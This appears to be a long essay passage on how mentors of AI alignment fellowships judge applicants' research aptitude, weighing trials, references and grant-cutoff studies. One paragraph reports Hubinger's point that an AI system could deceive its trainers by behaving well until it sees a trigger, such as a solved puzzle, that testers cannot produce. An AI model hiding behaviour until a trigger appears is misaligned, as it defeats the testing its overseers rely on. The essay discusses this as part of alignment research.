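Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, used much longer trials when it hired general research analysts in 2018. The work was not alignment research, but it was similar in that much of it was new to the organization, so nobody could show candidates what a good finished piece looked like. Muehlhauser (2019) gives an unusually frank account of the process in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*.

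Open Philanthropy screened résumés, gave candidates three paid work tests to do from home, and held interviews. Twelve people then came for a salaried three-month trial. Nearly all of them evaluated the impact of the organization's program on farm animal welfare, and each also did at least one project closer to their own interests. The organization hired four of the twelve, plus one person who skipped the trial because they had done so well on the tests.

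According to Muehlhauser, staff usually did not feel able to judge who would fit until about two months into the trial. He doubted they could do so much sooner than four to six weeks in, even with improvements. He also thought several of the people they did not hire might do excellent work there in the future.

These figures record when staff began to feel confident in their judgments, which may not be when those judgments became accurate. If the two coincided, MIRI's two weeks are too short, AFFINE's month and Nanda's five weeks are borderline, and a ten-week fellowship gives its mentor a fair picture only near the end, about when they have to decide on an extension. Better preparation could also have reduced the time staff needed, since Muehlhauser says that candidates lacked training materials and were unclear about how staff would evaluate them.

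Staff adapted some of the work tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years. These seemed fairer and more reliable than a new test that imitated the evaluation of a grant, but less like the real job. Staff learned something about fit from the new test, but it may have favored people who already knew certain ideas. Mentors face the same choice between reliable and realistic tests when they set selection problems. A trial partly avoids this choice, because the work is real and people have time to learn the ideas, but Muehlhauser found that some tasks within the trial were frustrating and uninformative too.

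### The mentor as both helper and judge

The most obvious weakness of a trial is that the mentor is grading work they helped to produce. Nanda says his main role as a supervisor is to lend fellows his research taste, for example in choosing a good problem or knowing when to leave a dead end. These are the abilities a trial is supposed to reveal. The mentor's share of the work is probably larger in conceptual research, where the mentor also supplies many of the objections. In the shutdown example, the better fellow stopped patching after two objections from the mentor. If the mentor had also remarked that every patch seems to create a new incentive, the fellow might have received the credit, and ten weeks later neither might remember who said it first.

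Nanda's own procedure partly avoids this. Participants mostly direct themselves during the exploration phase, because he is the only mentor for more than thirty people, so he chooses people before he has given them much help. But two people produce each project in the sprint, which creates a different problem of assigning credit.

A mentor with only three or four fellows could assign a small problem and help only by answering factual questions. This separates the fellow's ability from the mentor's, but it takes perhaps one week in ten and shares some weaknesses of the selection problem. It also doesn't show how well the fellow uses help, which the mentor wants to know.

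The fellow and mentor could use written notes to keep a dated record of who thought of what. Before each meeting, the fellow could write half a page on what they now believe, the strongest objection to it, and what they plan to do next, and the mentor would read it before speaking. The mentor could also write down their own objections and hold them back for a week to see which ones the fellow finds. A week's delay is substantial in a short program, so it is probably best to hold objections back only in the first few weeks.

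A second observer who has no stake in the project and has not worked on it, such as another mentor, could read the draft and question the fellow for an hour. The observer can't tell from the draft who had which idea, but, as in an oral defense, their questions will tend to expose a fellow who merely took the mentor's suggestion. Questioning four fellows would take four hours, which is manageable.

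None of this deals with how being judged affects the applicant. *AIRCS Workshop* is an account by someone who applied for an internship at MIRI in 2019. He passed a quiz, two calls and a paid two-day programming task, and MIRI then wanted to meet him at one of its workshops on AI risk before deciding. Some group exercises there seemed to him to require complete honesty about his feelings. In another, participants worked on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the staff helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He wanted to ask what a programmer would do at MIRI, but didn't. One staff member told him not to think of the workshop as an interview, but MIRI turned him down half a week after it ended.

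In a reply under *AIRCS Workshop*, the recruiter disputes some of the details, including the description of the exercises, but confirms that the workshop made the difference, which he considers reasonable. He also agrees that the double role is awkward and wishes he knew how to handle it better. This is one person's experience, and the job was in programming, but the same problem could do more damage in conceptual research, where progress often starts when someone asks what a word means or why anyone believes a premise. A fellow who holds back such questions to look competent will seem to agree more than they do, and the mentor will lose some of the best evidence about how they think.

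Conjecture worried about constant evaluation when it planned Refine, and AFFINE's experience suggests that telling people to relax does not work. It would be more credible to tell fellows in advance when the program will decide and on what grounds, and to name someone with no part in the decision to whom they can admit that they are stuck.

### People who show well in company

Trials take place among other people, and those who talk easily are likely to make a better impression. AFFINE's organizers made sociability an explicit criterion. They asked for "decent team players" in their proposal and hoped that rewarding cooperation would offset the competition for the ten places. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later mentored at the seminar, commented on the proposal that this seemed a bad way to select for amazing scientists and could exclude some of the most interesting candidates. One of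 the organizers, plex, replied that they wanted to keep out people who are recklessly disruptive, or overconfident and incurious, but not disagreeable people who care about the truth or a "weird genius with odd social norms".

That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to someone the mentor has known for ten days. Quiet people are a separate difficulty, because they break no rule and are easy to overlook. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who did alignment research at MIRI for about seven years, commented that he needs a lot of time set aside for thinking alone, and suggested that the seminar protect some, for instance with two-hour solitary walks. Organizers who think the most valuable activity is standing around a whiteboard could easily underrate someone like him.

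The applicant in *AIRCS Workshop* had taken less part in discussions than others, partly because the talks were too general for him to say anything concrete, and he suspected that this counted against him. The recruiter gave a different reason, that the applicant knew too little about AI safety to be a good fit right away. He had guessed this beforehand and felt that the workshop proved him right. It may have, but an observer who arrives with a guess can easily read silence as confirmation, so a second observer who hadn't heard the guess would have been a useful check.

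The simplest remedy is to give written contributions as much weight as spoken ones. Open Philanthropy graded its work tests without knowing who had written them. A mentor who knows everyone's project in a stream of four people can't do that, but a reader from another stream can.

### One project is a small sample

Most short trials would show even a perfect observer only how one project went. A good researcher can have bad luck with a problem, and a weaker one can happen to get a problem that is quickly solved. Suppose people's scores on two projects correlate at 0.3, and each score is the person's ability plus independent luck. A score on one project then correlates with ability at about 0.55, the square root of 0.3. The average over three projects would correlate at about 0.75. So a mentor could judge ability much better from several projects, if each were as informative as the original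 one.

Nanda's exploration phase partly does this, with several small projects before the sprint, and so did Open Philanthropy's trial, where most people did at least two. But cost limits the number of projects. Open Philanthropy paid for 36 person-months of trials and hired four people, or nine person-months per hire. Trials are also hard on candidates. Those at Open Philanthropy found theirs more stressful than staff had realized, and Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find time even for his part-time weeks. Someone with a job and small children could do a 20-hour selection problem over a few weekends but could not spend a month at a residential program.

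Conceptual research projects also can't be made very short without changing what they measure. A fellow on a ten-week program could do three projects of about three weeks each, but would learn to pick questions that yield something in three weeks. Benson-Tilsen's advice to AFFINE suggests a partial answer. He feared that final presentations would push people toward publishable results, so he proposed giving participants full credit for presenting a basic question they had kept thinking about and explaining why the obvious answers don't satisfy them. A mentor could similarly judge each short project by how much the fellow's understanding of the question improved. That would make three projects feasible, but the mentor would have to grade understanding without a result to check it against.

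## The case for relying on habits of thought, past work and references

A newcomer's thesis supervisor or collaborator may already know what a mentor is trying to find out by setting several short projects. They have usually seen the newcomer choose questions, get stuck, give up on ideas and recover, all when no admission decision was at stake. Suppose again that any two project scores correlate at 0.3. The average over six projects would then correlate with ability at about 0.85, compared with 0.55 for a single project. No ten-week program has room for six serious projects, but somebody who worked with the newcomer for three years may have watched that many.

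This argument assumes that people keep the same way of working when they move to a new place, and that those who have seen it can describe it to someone who hasn't. The evidence for both comes mostly from mentors and hiring managers, who report what they value but rarely check whether it predicts later results.

### What seven mentors looked for

In February 2023 a contractor for MATS reported on interviews with seven current and former mentors about the summer and autumn cohorts of 2022. The interviews covered which fellows the mentors had found most promising, what made those fellows stand out, and what the others lacked.

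Mentors named endurance as one quality that set the best fellows apart. They said that many fellows lost heart when they didn't quickly find a promising direction or when their first one or two failed, while the best stayed curious and energetic without a clear direction. In the first month of conceptual work, such a fellow might see counterexamples refute two definitions of a "safe" agent and come to the next meeting with a note on what the definitions had in common. But a fellow may also be cheerful because they haven't understood how serious an objection is, and a gloomy fellow may have understood it perfectly.

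Mentors also valued resourcefulness, especially when a fellow was stuck. Their promising fellows read related work, emailed people, found a relevant online forum, or asked other fellows and nearby researchers, which saved the mentor time. Many others wasted time working things out alone and rarely talked to anyone else in the program. A theory fellow who doubts that an agent must be able to rank every pair of outcomes might find the economists who have studied this and send one of them a precise paragraph about it within days. But asking for help is easier for people who already know whom to ask, and a month of messages and reading can be another way of avoiding the problem. Someone like Benson-Tilsen, who needs a lot of time to think alone, would look unresourceful by this standard.

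Another quality was a strong, concrete model of AI safety, meaning roughly a detailed picture of how AI systems could go wrong and why. Mentors disagreed about how to develop one. Some recommended talking to people who already have good models and spending a long time on problems, and one saw no good substitute for working closely with a mentor who has one. Others stressed thinking about the problem for oneself. Mentors also thought people undervalue reading, and one had read everything on Paul Christiano's alignment blog. By the fourth week, a mentor can ask the fellow to go through one failure step by step and name the step they doubt most, which is hard to do if the fellow has only adopted someone else's picture. The mentor may, however, judge a model strong because it resembles their own.

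Some mentors, mostly those who studied language models, wanted skill in machine learning and a lot of practice with such models. In conceptual work the equivalent is presumably skill in mathematics or philosophy, which shows early, for example when a fellow finds a gap in a published proof. A university transcript also shows this skill better than it shows other qualities, so a mentor can easily give it too much weight.

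Finally, mentors wanted fellows who could say briefly what they had done and where they were stuck, and who could steer a meeting. When a fellow gets one hour a week, spending 40 minutes retelling the week leaves the mentor little time to help. A good opening in the third week might be "my argument needs this assumption, I can't justify it, and here is what breaks without it". But poor communication can also hide ability. In a later survey, a MATS mentor described one or two fellows as "hidden talents" who were kept from being great researchers by a weakness such as communication.

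The interviewer did not report how many of the seven mentors named each quality, or whether the fellows who had it did better afterward.

### Did the mentors mean "smarter"?

Akash, the interviewer and a former PhD student in clinical psychology, had not expected mentors to talk so much about social skills, mental health and motivation, and wondered whether the questions had invited it. But mentors often listed these among their first three answers, even when the questions were very open. Junior people who talked to Akash about what they lacked often mentioned other things, such as genius or a PhD.

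Readers suggested that mentors might be uncomfortable saying that their better fellows were smarter. Akash replied that there are polite ways to say it, such as praising someone's reasoning, judgment or research taste, and that mentors had rarely used them. Of the common answers, the one about strong models came closest. Another reader thought that every quality on the list except endurance correlates strongly with being smart, so the mentors might have been describing intelligence politely. In another post, Akash lists a question to ask nearly every researcher about the qualities they look for "beyond general intelligence", which seems to assume that they already look for intelligence.

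Range restriction could explain the answers even if the mentors weren't being polite. They had mostly chosen these fellows with hard selection problems, so the fellows were already good at such problems. The fellows would have differed fairly little in cleverness, but they could have differed in morale as much as any other group. The mentors may therefore be right that persistence distinguished their best fellows, but a mentor who admitted applicants for persistence alone would still choose badly.

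One commenter, who had supervised machine learning researchers for about eight years, would nearly always choose someone in the top 10% on two or three of these skills over someone with a world-class mathematics olympiad result who was no better than the 70th percentile on the skills. The commenter assumed that every candidate could get above-average grades in a technical degree at a good university, and thought that some formal and theoretical areas of alignment very likely need to recruit mostly for something like genius. Those areas include a good part of conceptual research, so the interviews are weaker evidence for a theory mentor than for others.

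Akash considered all the qualities at least somewhat malleable and hoped readers would work on them. One researcher agreed, estimating that he had been two standard deviations less relentless and motivated a year earlier. This is encouraging for newcomers, but if people can change that much in a year, a reference from two years ago may be badly out of date.

### Depth, breadth and taste

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) lists three things MATS selects for and tries to develop. Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it. Breadth is familiarity with the organizations and agendas in AI safety, a large stock of theorems and ideas from different fields, and the ability to review a literature. Taste is research taste, which for MATS also includes judging how to measure progress and when to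 abandon a line of work.

Past work shows depth fairly well, and a mentor can confirm it in the first week by discussing a proof the fellow has written. To judge breadth, a mentor might watch whether the fellow notices that the shutdown problem resembles the economists' problem of an employee whose interests differ from the employer's, and can say where the resemblance ends. People who have spent years around the field will seem broader than equally able people who have not, but the difference may disappear after a month of reading.

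Research taste is the quality a conceptual mentor most wants to find and can least easily check. In the second week, the mentor could ask the fellow to rank three possible questions and write down what would make them drop each one. Two weeks later, the mentor can see whether the fellow kept to those reasons or found better ones. But there will be no results by then, so a fellow who seems to have good taste may just have chosen what the mentor would have chosen.

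At the end of the winter program, fellows rated their own improvement out of ten, averaging 1.93 for breadth, 1.53 for depth and 1.35 for taste. Self-ratings are weak evidence and the differences are small, but the results fit the idea that taste is the hardest of the three to teach in ten weeks, and so the one to look for at admission.

### Which type of researcher conceptual work needs

MATS staff sorted researchers differently, into three types, after interviewing 31 senior people in AI safety in 2024. As yams, Jones and colleagues define them, Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory with current experiments. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from a steady flow of results. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are strongest as communicators and managers.

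Conceptual work mainly needs Connectors, though the match is imperfect because most Connectors can also design and run experiments, and the interviews were mostly about research close to current AI systems. A fellow who patiently works out the consequences of someone else's axioms might do well with the habits of an Iterator.

Past work reveals some of these types better than others. According to yams and colleagues, if two postdocs have spent equally long in academia and their papers are of equal quality, the one with more papers can be taken as the better Iterator. Connectors are extremely difficult to identify in advance. They take a long time to produce anything useful, and often nobody recognizes their potential until they are contributing to the field or at least talking regularly with people in it. A few interviewees thought intelligence measures or a programming test would be enough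 to find them, but the most widely supported method was long conversation with more than one expert, usually over several weeks.

So a thin publication record is weak evidence against a would-be conceptual researcher. Even for fellows in general, *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, calls publication a "narrow outcome". It is probably more useful to read what the person wrote before and after a serious objection. If someone published an argument on a forum, received a damaging comment and came back three months later with a different argument, the mentor can see how they respond to criticism over a year rather than the week a trial covers. Such a sequence can mislead, since the commenter may have supplied the better idea, and lately an AI system may have written part of the new argument.

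In the first month, a promising Connector might hear about the small agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be neutral about the length of a game, and ask which assumption of Thornley's theorem those agents violate and whether a larger system would violate it too. The links a person draws can also lack substance, and one interviewee remarked that plenty of people have big ideas that are not very good. Even so, yams and colleagues advise against putting too much weight on a Connector's short-term output, because they think doing so harms the development of people who need regular contact with others in the field to learn to reason about it.

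### Arguments that nobody asked for

Yudkowsky (2022) sets a much more demanding criterion in *AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons for disaster that Hebbar and Soares used in their selection problems. He wrote that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, and that what counts is "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you". He had little hope of real alignment work from people who had waited for someone else to persuade them.

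He also distrusted famous achievements in fields where people quickly learn whether a result is good. He argued that people in those fields may do worse without that feedback, and may have chosen their field because their talent would be easy to see there. He conceded that highly talented people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially in their twenties, have better chances than a random person.

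Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and MATS mentor, objected in the comments. When Yudkowsky asked which difficulties his list had left out, Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One was that trainers can never rule out deception by testing an AI system on harder and harder cases. The system could wait for a signal that it can recognize but they can't produce, such as the solution to a puzzle that nobody can yet solve. Another commenter, defending Yudkowsky, said his complaint was that nobody else seemed to be discovering new items for the list, and added that Hubinger's best-known earlier paper on the subject had seemed "prompted".

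Taken literally, the criterion excludes nearly everyone, because people usually hear about alignment from somebody else. Yudkowsky acknowledged that several earlier writers, including Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, could count as having told him the topic was important. His point is more useful in a weaker form, as a test of whether someone who has heard of the problem goes on to find difficulties that were not in the reading.

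Even the weaker form is hard to turn into a test, because a test is itself a prompt. Yudkowsky (2022) tried anyway in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, inviting readers to beat his own list of principles for a limited AI that carries out one task without destroying the world. He said that he didn't really believe in such tests and might fail one built around what someone else found easy. One reader wrote fifteen principles in about 40 minutes. A reply called it the best list so far, but another reader thought that the third principle, an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, could lead the AI to destroy the world. Christiano expected the outcome to come down to taste and did not find the exercise useful. If two leading researchers disagree about whether the list is worth writing, a mentor should not expect much from a score on it.

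This is a good argument for looking at the past, since only work that a person did before anyone asked can show what they do unasked. The mentor can also watch for unprompted questions in the first month. Suppose a fellow is reading about POST, Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem, and thinks of two futures in which people switch the agent off at the same moment. In one of them, the agent has already built a second agent that keeps collecting coins. The two futures last equally long for the first agent, so POST lets it prefer the one with the successor. Without being prompted, the fellow asks whether "length" has to include everything the agent builds.

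A mentor learns more from hearing this than from most prepared answers. But the fellow may have read an old objection somewhere and forgotten where, so the mentor should also ask what follows from it. MIRI's abridged version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, omits the criterion. Yudkowsky may have dropped it only to save space, but the omission is one more reason not to treat it as a rule for admission.

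### Why employers trust people who have worked with the candidate

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety, and published its findings in 2026. The interviewees said the strongest evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. They considered this far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organizations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so a hire who turns out to need constant help is a serious problem.

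They considered an ordinary academic letter nearly worthless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted a calibrated judge, whose praise is informative because the reader knows how often the judge gives it. Suppose a third of candidates would do well. If a professor praises everybody, a candidate's estimated chance of doing well is still a third after the reader sees the letter. If another referee gives the top rating to 60 percent of those who would do well and to 15 percent of the rest, a top rating raises that chance to two thirds.

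Interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each departing fellow, covering qualities such as taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS already does something like this at admission. According to its *Winter 2026*, MATS contacts the referees of applicants whose early evaluations justify it and sends them its own questions instead of asking for a letter. Applicants for summer 2026 could list up to two referees, according to the unsigned analysis *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026).

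A theory mentor could ask referees more pointed questions, such as when the applicant last gave up an idea they liked and who found the flaw. The answers would also help during the first month. If a referee wrote that the applicant abandons ideas too early, the mentor can watch for that when the first counterexample turns up. The mentor might see the trait even if it isn't there, so it may be better to reread the reference after two weeks than just before the first meeting.

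This evidence has limits. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It sells nothing, but it depends on funders who value fellowships as a route into jobs, and the findings support that view. Hiring managers described which signals they trust, but those signals may predict little. Most of the jobs were in experimental or engineering work, where a former colleague can point to experiments or code that ran. In conceptual work, a former colleague has the same trouble as the mentor in judging whether the ideas were good. Interviewees said that even three months of direct observation in a fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

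### People without the right acquaintances

One objection to references is that they favor people with access to established researchers. A student in Berkeley can work with a well-known alignment researcher for a summer, while an equally able student elsewhere may never meet one, so only the first gets a reference that the field knows how to interpret. The problem is worse for conceptual researchers. According to yams and colleagues, Connectors develop by talking to professionals, who are short of time and work mostly in "gated-access communities". People outside those communities miss the training as well as the reference. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* accuses the field of an "inward-only perspective" on hiring for generalist jobs.

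Access also affects the judges. One mentor in the winter 2023–24 program knew at least one applicant socially, raised the conflict of interest with MATS, and then had to score all applicants in a spreadsheet. The mentor complained that this took a lot of time "without offering huge benefits". Perhaps the scores would have come out the same, but mentors can't easily tell this about their own judgment.

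Defenders of references can reply that fellowships give people without contacts in the field a way to earn references. A fellow who arrives knowing nobody leaves with a mentor's evaluation that employers trust, and this is a large part of what a fellowship is for. This reply works for employers hiring former fellows, but it is much weaker for mentors choosing fellows, because if admission depends on references from inside the field, the people who most need the fellowship can't get in.

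Selection problems and trials also favor insiders, as the ELK contest and AFFINE's seminar showed in different ways, so dropping references would not make admission fair. A mentor can reduce the unfairness by letting a strong reference help an applicant but never counting the lack of one against them. The mentor can also ask referees outside the field specific questions. A mathematician who has never heard of the shutdown problem can still say whether a student was the first to notice a flaw in an argument, and how the student behaved when nothing worked for six weeks.

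Applicants without referees can also build a public record, which takes time but no introductions. Yudkowsky doubted that funders could recognize talent in advance and had more hope in promising large payments afterward to anyone who produced good work. That would not require a referee, but someone would have to be able to recognize good conceptual work from a stranger.

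## The case that a few weeks are too short to tell

An expert can recognize good conceptual work only once it exists, and in this field producing it often takes years. For example, in 2010 Armstrong proposed making an agent indifferent to shutdown, and Thornley's theorem came in 2024. People who think a short program can't settle the question of aptitude can argue that in ten weeks mentors mostly see how far a fellow had got before arriving.

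### How a head start can look like talent

Suppose one unit is what an average newcomer learns about conceptual alignment research in a month. One fellow arrives after a year of reading, with 12 units, and gains one a month. Another, a physicist who heard about the shutdown problem a week ago, arrives with none and gains two a month. After ten weeks the first has about 14 units and the second about 5, so almost any mentor would prefer the first. The physicist catches up after a year, and after three years has 72 units to the first fellow's 48.

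The same thing happens in a larger group. Suppose head starts vary with a standard deviation of 6 units, learning rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 units a month, and the two are unrelated. After *t* months, the correlation between how much fellows know and how fast they learn is 0.4*t* divided by the square root of 36 + (0.4*t*)². That is about 0.16 after ten weeks, 0.62 after a year and 0.92 after three years. On these assumptions, a mentor who ranks fellows by what they can do at the end of ten weeks ranks them almost entirely by head start.

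The mentor could instead grade improvement by comparing a fellow's ability in the first and last weeks. This works well if the grades are precise. If each grade has a random error of 1 unit, measured improvement correlates with learning rate at 0.58. If the error is 3 units, the correlation falls to 0.23, because ten weeks of learning is small compared with the error. The error in grades for conceptual work is probably closer to 3 units.

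The model makes an important assumption that favors the skeptics, which is that head starts are unrelated to ability. But many people have read about alignment for a year because they learn quickly or care a lot, and a mentor would want to know both. A mentor learns much less from a head start that came from living near other researchers or having free time.

### Refine's three months

Refine is the clearest attempt to produce independent conceptual researchers in a short program. Conjecture, an alignment company, hosted it from August to October 2022. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted more people like Christiano, Kosoy and Wentworth, who each had their own research agenda. He thought newcomers who train under such researchers also absorb their mentors' way of seeing the problem, which makes it harder to find a different one.

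Shimi looked for people who keep working on a question that confuses them, trying new angles until one works. He valued curiosity about subjects that alignment researchers rarely discuss, and he saw experience in alignment as partly a drawback, because it can narrow a person's idea of what makes sense. Applicants did a work task and could expect a decision in about a month. He chose five people, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Refine paid for their travel and housing and gave them about $3,000 a month.

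The plan was to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on why alignment is hard to study, then ten weeks on the participants' own ideas. A participant would propose an idea and discuss with Shimi what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about the failure. They would then pursue any new questions it raised, or write it up and start another if it led nowhere. Shimi was everyone's generalist mentor, and five established researchers, including Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth, had agreed to look at some of the results.

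Participants published about 25 posts. Those listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page include a proposal for tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, an argument for treating AI safety like other engineering safety problems, and a post titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time". A mentor who graded that last participant by steady progress might have counted the discovery as a setback, though it could equally be the most useful thing that happened in the three months.

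Shimi published his assessment a few weeks after the program ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the outcome zero out of five against his original aim.

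He was still happy with much of how the program went. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he noted that some participants had already worked in alignment and that other researchers gave negative feedback. All five participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had helped them more than what they would otherwise have done. He expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions eventually.

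Shimi blamed recruitment and the program's structure rather than its length. He thought his recruits were too alike because he had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, which were never going to reach linguists or sociologists. He also wished he had selected harder for four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment right away, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generating one's own ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these overall, but each was weak on at least one. He thought the program should have begun with more structured exercises, such as finding as many holes as possible in existing accounts of alignment.

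Refine did not run a second cohort. Shimi wrote that hitting the original target would take more effort, that MATS was already expanding conceptual research and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas, and that his team's research at Conjecture was more fundamental and more neglected. He had also come to doubt the target itself, arguing that creating new researchers leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. In a reply under *What I Learned Running Refine*, he added that when he conceived the program, people outside America had no in-person option, and no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. The one thing he did not expect MATS to take over was recruiting people with very different backgrounds.

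More than a year later, a researcher who had talked to Shimi about the program called it more of a success than Shimi had. They thought it a bit harsh to count only wholly new directions, because even a program that did everything right would rarely produce one and would usually succeed by producing variations on existing approaches. They also agreed with another researcher that three months was clearly too short. The second researcher suggested asking established alignment thinkers whether participants were well on the way to new directions, for example because they didn't avoid the hard parts and were good at both producing and discarding ideas. This is a fairer standard for three months, but it relies on the same expert impressions that the skeptics distrust.

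Five people are also too few to say much about the method. If such a program had a 10 percent chance of turning each participant into the kind of researcher Shimi wanted, there would be a 59 percent chance that none of the five became one. With a 30 percent success rate, that chance would still be about 17 percent. The result is strong evidence only against success rates of nearly 50 percent or more, and few people would have expected rates that high. When a reader asked for comparable figures from other programs for conceptual researchers, Shimi knew of none.

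Later events give the skeptics some support. In 2023 Tamsin Leake, one of the five, founded Orthogonal, a small organization that works on giving AI systems mathematically specified goals. The same year another, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, co-founded Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models, to how neural networks develop during training. Shimi could not have counted either in November 2022, but an assessment a year later could have considered both. It is unclear whether he would count them now, or how much Refine contributed, since four of the five had been thinking about alignment before they came and Timaeus had several founders.

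### Late developers in mathematics

Mathematics, where people can check results, has better-known examples of late achievers. June Huh left high school hoping to become a poet, then studied physics and astronomy at university in Seoul. He became serious about mathematics only near the end of his degree, when he attended lectures by the Fields medalist Heisuke Hironaka. Hironaka recommended him for graduate study, but Huh's grades were undistinguished, and all but one of about a dozen American doctoral programs rejected him. As a graduate student he proved a conjecture about graph coloring that had been open for about forty years, and in 2022 he won a Fields Medal.

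Yitang Zhang finished his doctorate in 1991 and then spent years without an academic post, working for a time at a sandwich shop. In 2013, when he was a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire in his late fifties, he proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this before for any fixed gap.

Zhang's great result came late, but his ability may not have, since he had been a strong student in Beijing. Huh, by contrast, became interested in mathematics late. Someone who then spent a long time with him noticed his ability before any admissions committee did, so his story is also evidence for relying on referees who know the applicant well.

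Such stories are a biased sample, because people write profiles of the rejected applicant who won a Fields Medal but not of the one who went on to do nothing remarkable in mathematics. Even if most good researchers developed late, early promise could still be useful evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 fellows will eventually do good work, and that eight of those 20 look promising by week ten, as do eight of the other 80. Then 12 of the 20 good researchers showed no special promise in the program, but half of the promising fellows do good work, compared with about 14 percent of the rest (12 of 84). A mentor can't learn from a list of late developers, however long, which of these percentages applies to their own fellows.

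### Scientists who just missed a grant

Studies of grant applicants avoid this bias because they start from everyone who applied, including people who could no longer be traced later. They also come close to an experiment. Applicants who score just above a funding cutoff are very similar to those who score just below it, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the funding decision.

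Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch program that gives grants to recent PhDs with a strict cutoff. The Matthew effect is the tendency of recognition to go to people who already have it. Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant from the same program, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, the narrow winners had received an average of about €180,000 more in research funding, excluding the first €250,000 grant. By 2018, 28 percent of them were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers.

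But the narrow winners did not publish more than the narrow losers, and other researchers did not cite them more. Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant. Only 40 percent of them did, compared with 59 percent of the winners, and the difference was not due to losers leaving academia or the country. About a quarter of the losers who applied won the grant. If losers had applied as often as winners and still won a quarter of the time, about 15 percent of all losers would have won instead of 10 percent, which would have closed nearly a third of the gap.

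A mentor's early verdict on a fellow can look correct because it affected the fellow's career. If a mentor recommends one of two equally able fellows for an extension, that fellow will probably have the better career, and the other may not apply again. The program may then conclude that the mentor judged them well.

The Dutch study also contains evidence for early judgments. Across the whole range of scores, applicants whom reviewers ranked higher had stronger publication records after the competition. They also had stronger records before it, and the relationship was about the same at both times. The rankings predicted later output, but perhaps only because reviewers could read the applicants' publication lists. We can't tell from the data whether those lists reflected lasting ability or an early lead that persisted.

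In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, worth about $1.3 million over five years. The 561 who narrowly won and the 623 who narrowly missed did not differ on any of eleven characteristics measured beforehand, such as earlier publications and citations.

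Researchers who narrowly missed a National Institutes of Health grant published about as many papers per person over the next ten years as those who narrowly won one. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the narrow winners, although the near-miss group received about $290,000 less per person from the agency in that period. These figures cover only people who stayed in the agency's system, however, and a near miss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by about 12.6 percentage points.

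The rejected scientists who remained might have looked better only because rejection drove out the weaker ones. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed enough winners with many papers but few highly cited ones to match the rejected group's dropout rate. The rejected scientists were still ahead, so they conclude that the setback itself seems to have improved the people who persevered.

That conclusion now looks doubtful. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication with 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, also found that among applicants who applied again, those narrowly rejected the first time had more citations between the two applications than those narrowly funded. But when it included people who never applied again, the two groups had about the same number of citations after the first decision. This is probably because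 rejected scientists tend to try again if their work is already well cited, while funded scientists try again regardless. One referee thought that a single Austrian funder accounted for the setback effect.

The replication confirmed the Matthew effect in a weaker form. Near the cutoff, 20 percent of funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18 percent of unfunded ones, a difference that could be chance. Across all applicants the effect was more robust, and came mainly from funded people applying again more often. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that winners of early grants also later raised more research income, but overall did not differ from unsuccessful applicants in other academic outputs. However, women who won gained more citations and influence than women who did not.

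The grant studies support part of the skeptics' case. Decisions near a cutoff are close to arbitrary, they affect careers anyway, and some people who narrowly miss the cutoff do excellent work if they stay in the field. The studies don't show that a mentor is wrong about a fellow who is far below the cutoff. Grant applicants have years of training and a publication record, and their field has more than one funder. A newcomer to conceptual alignment who is turned down by the two or three suitable programs may have no other options, so a discouraging verdict could do more harm than a rejected grant.

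### Somebody still has to choose

A mentor can't answer an application for an extension with "it is too early to tell", because the fellow's funding ends in December either way. The evidence doesn't justify dismissing early impressions entirely, which would mean choosing fellows by lottery. Aptitude sometimes shows early, as it did when MIRI hired Garrabrant.

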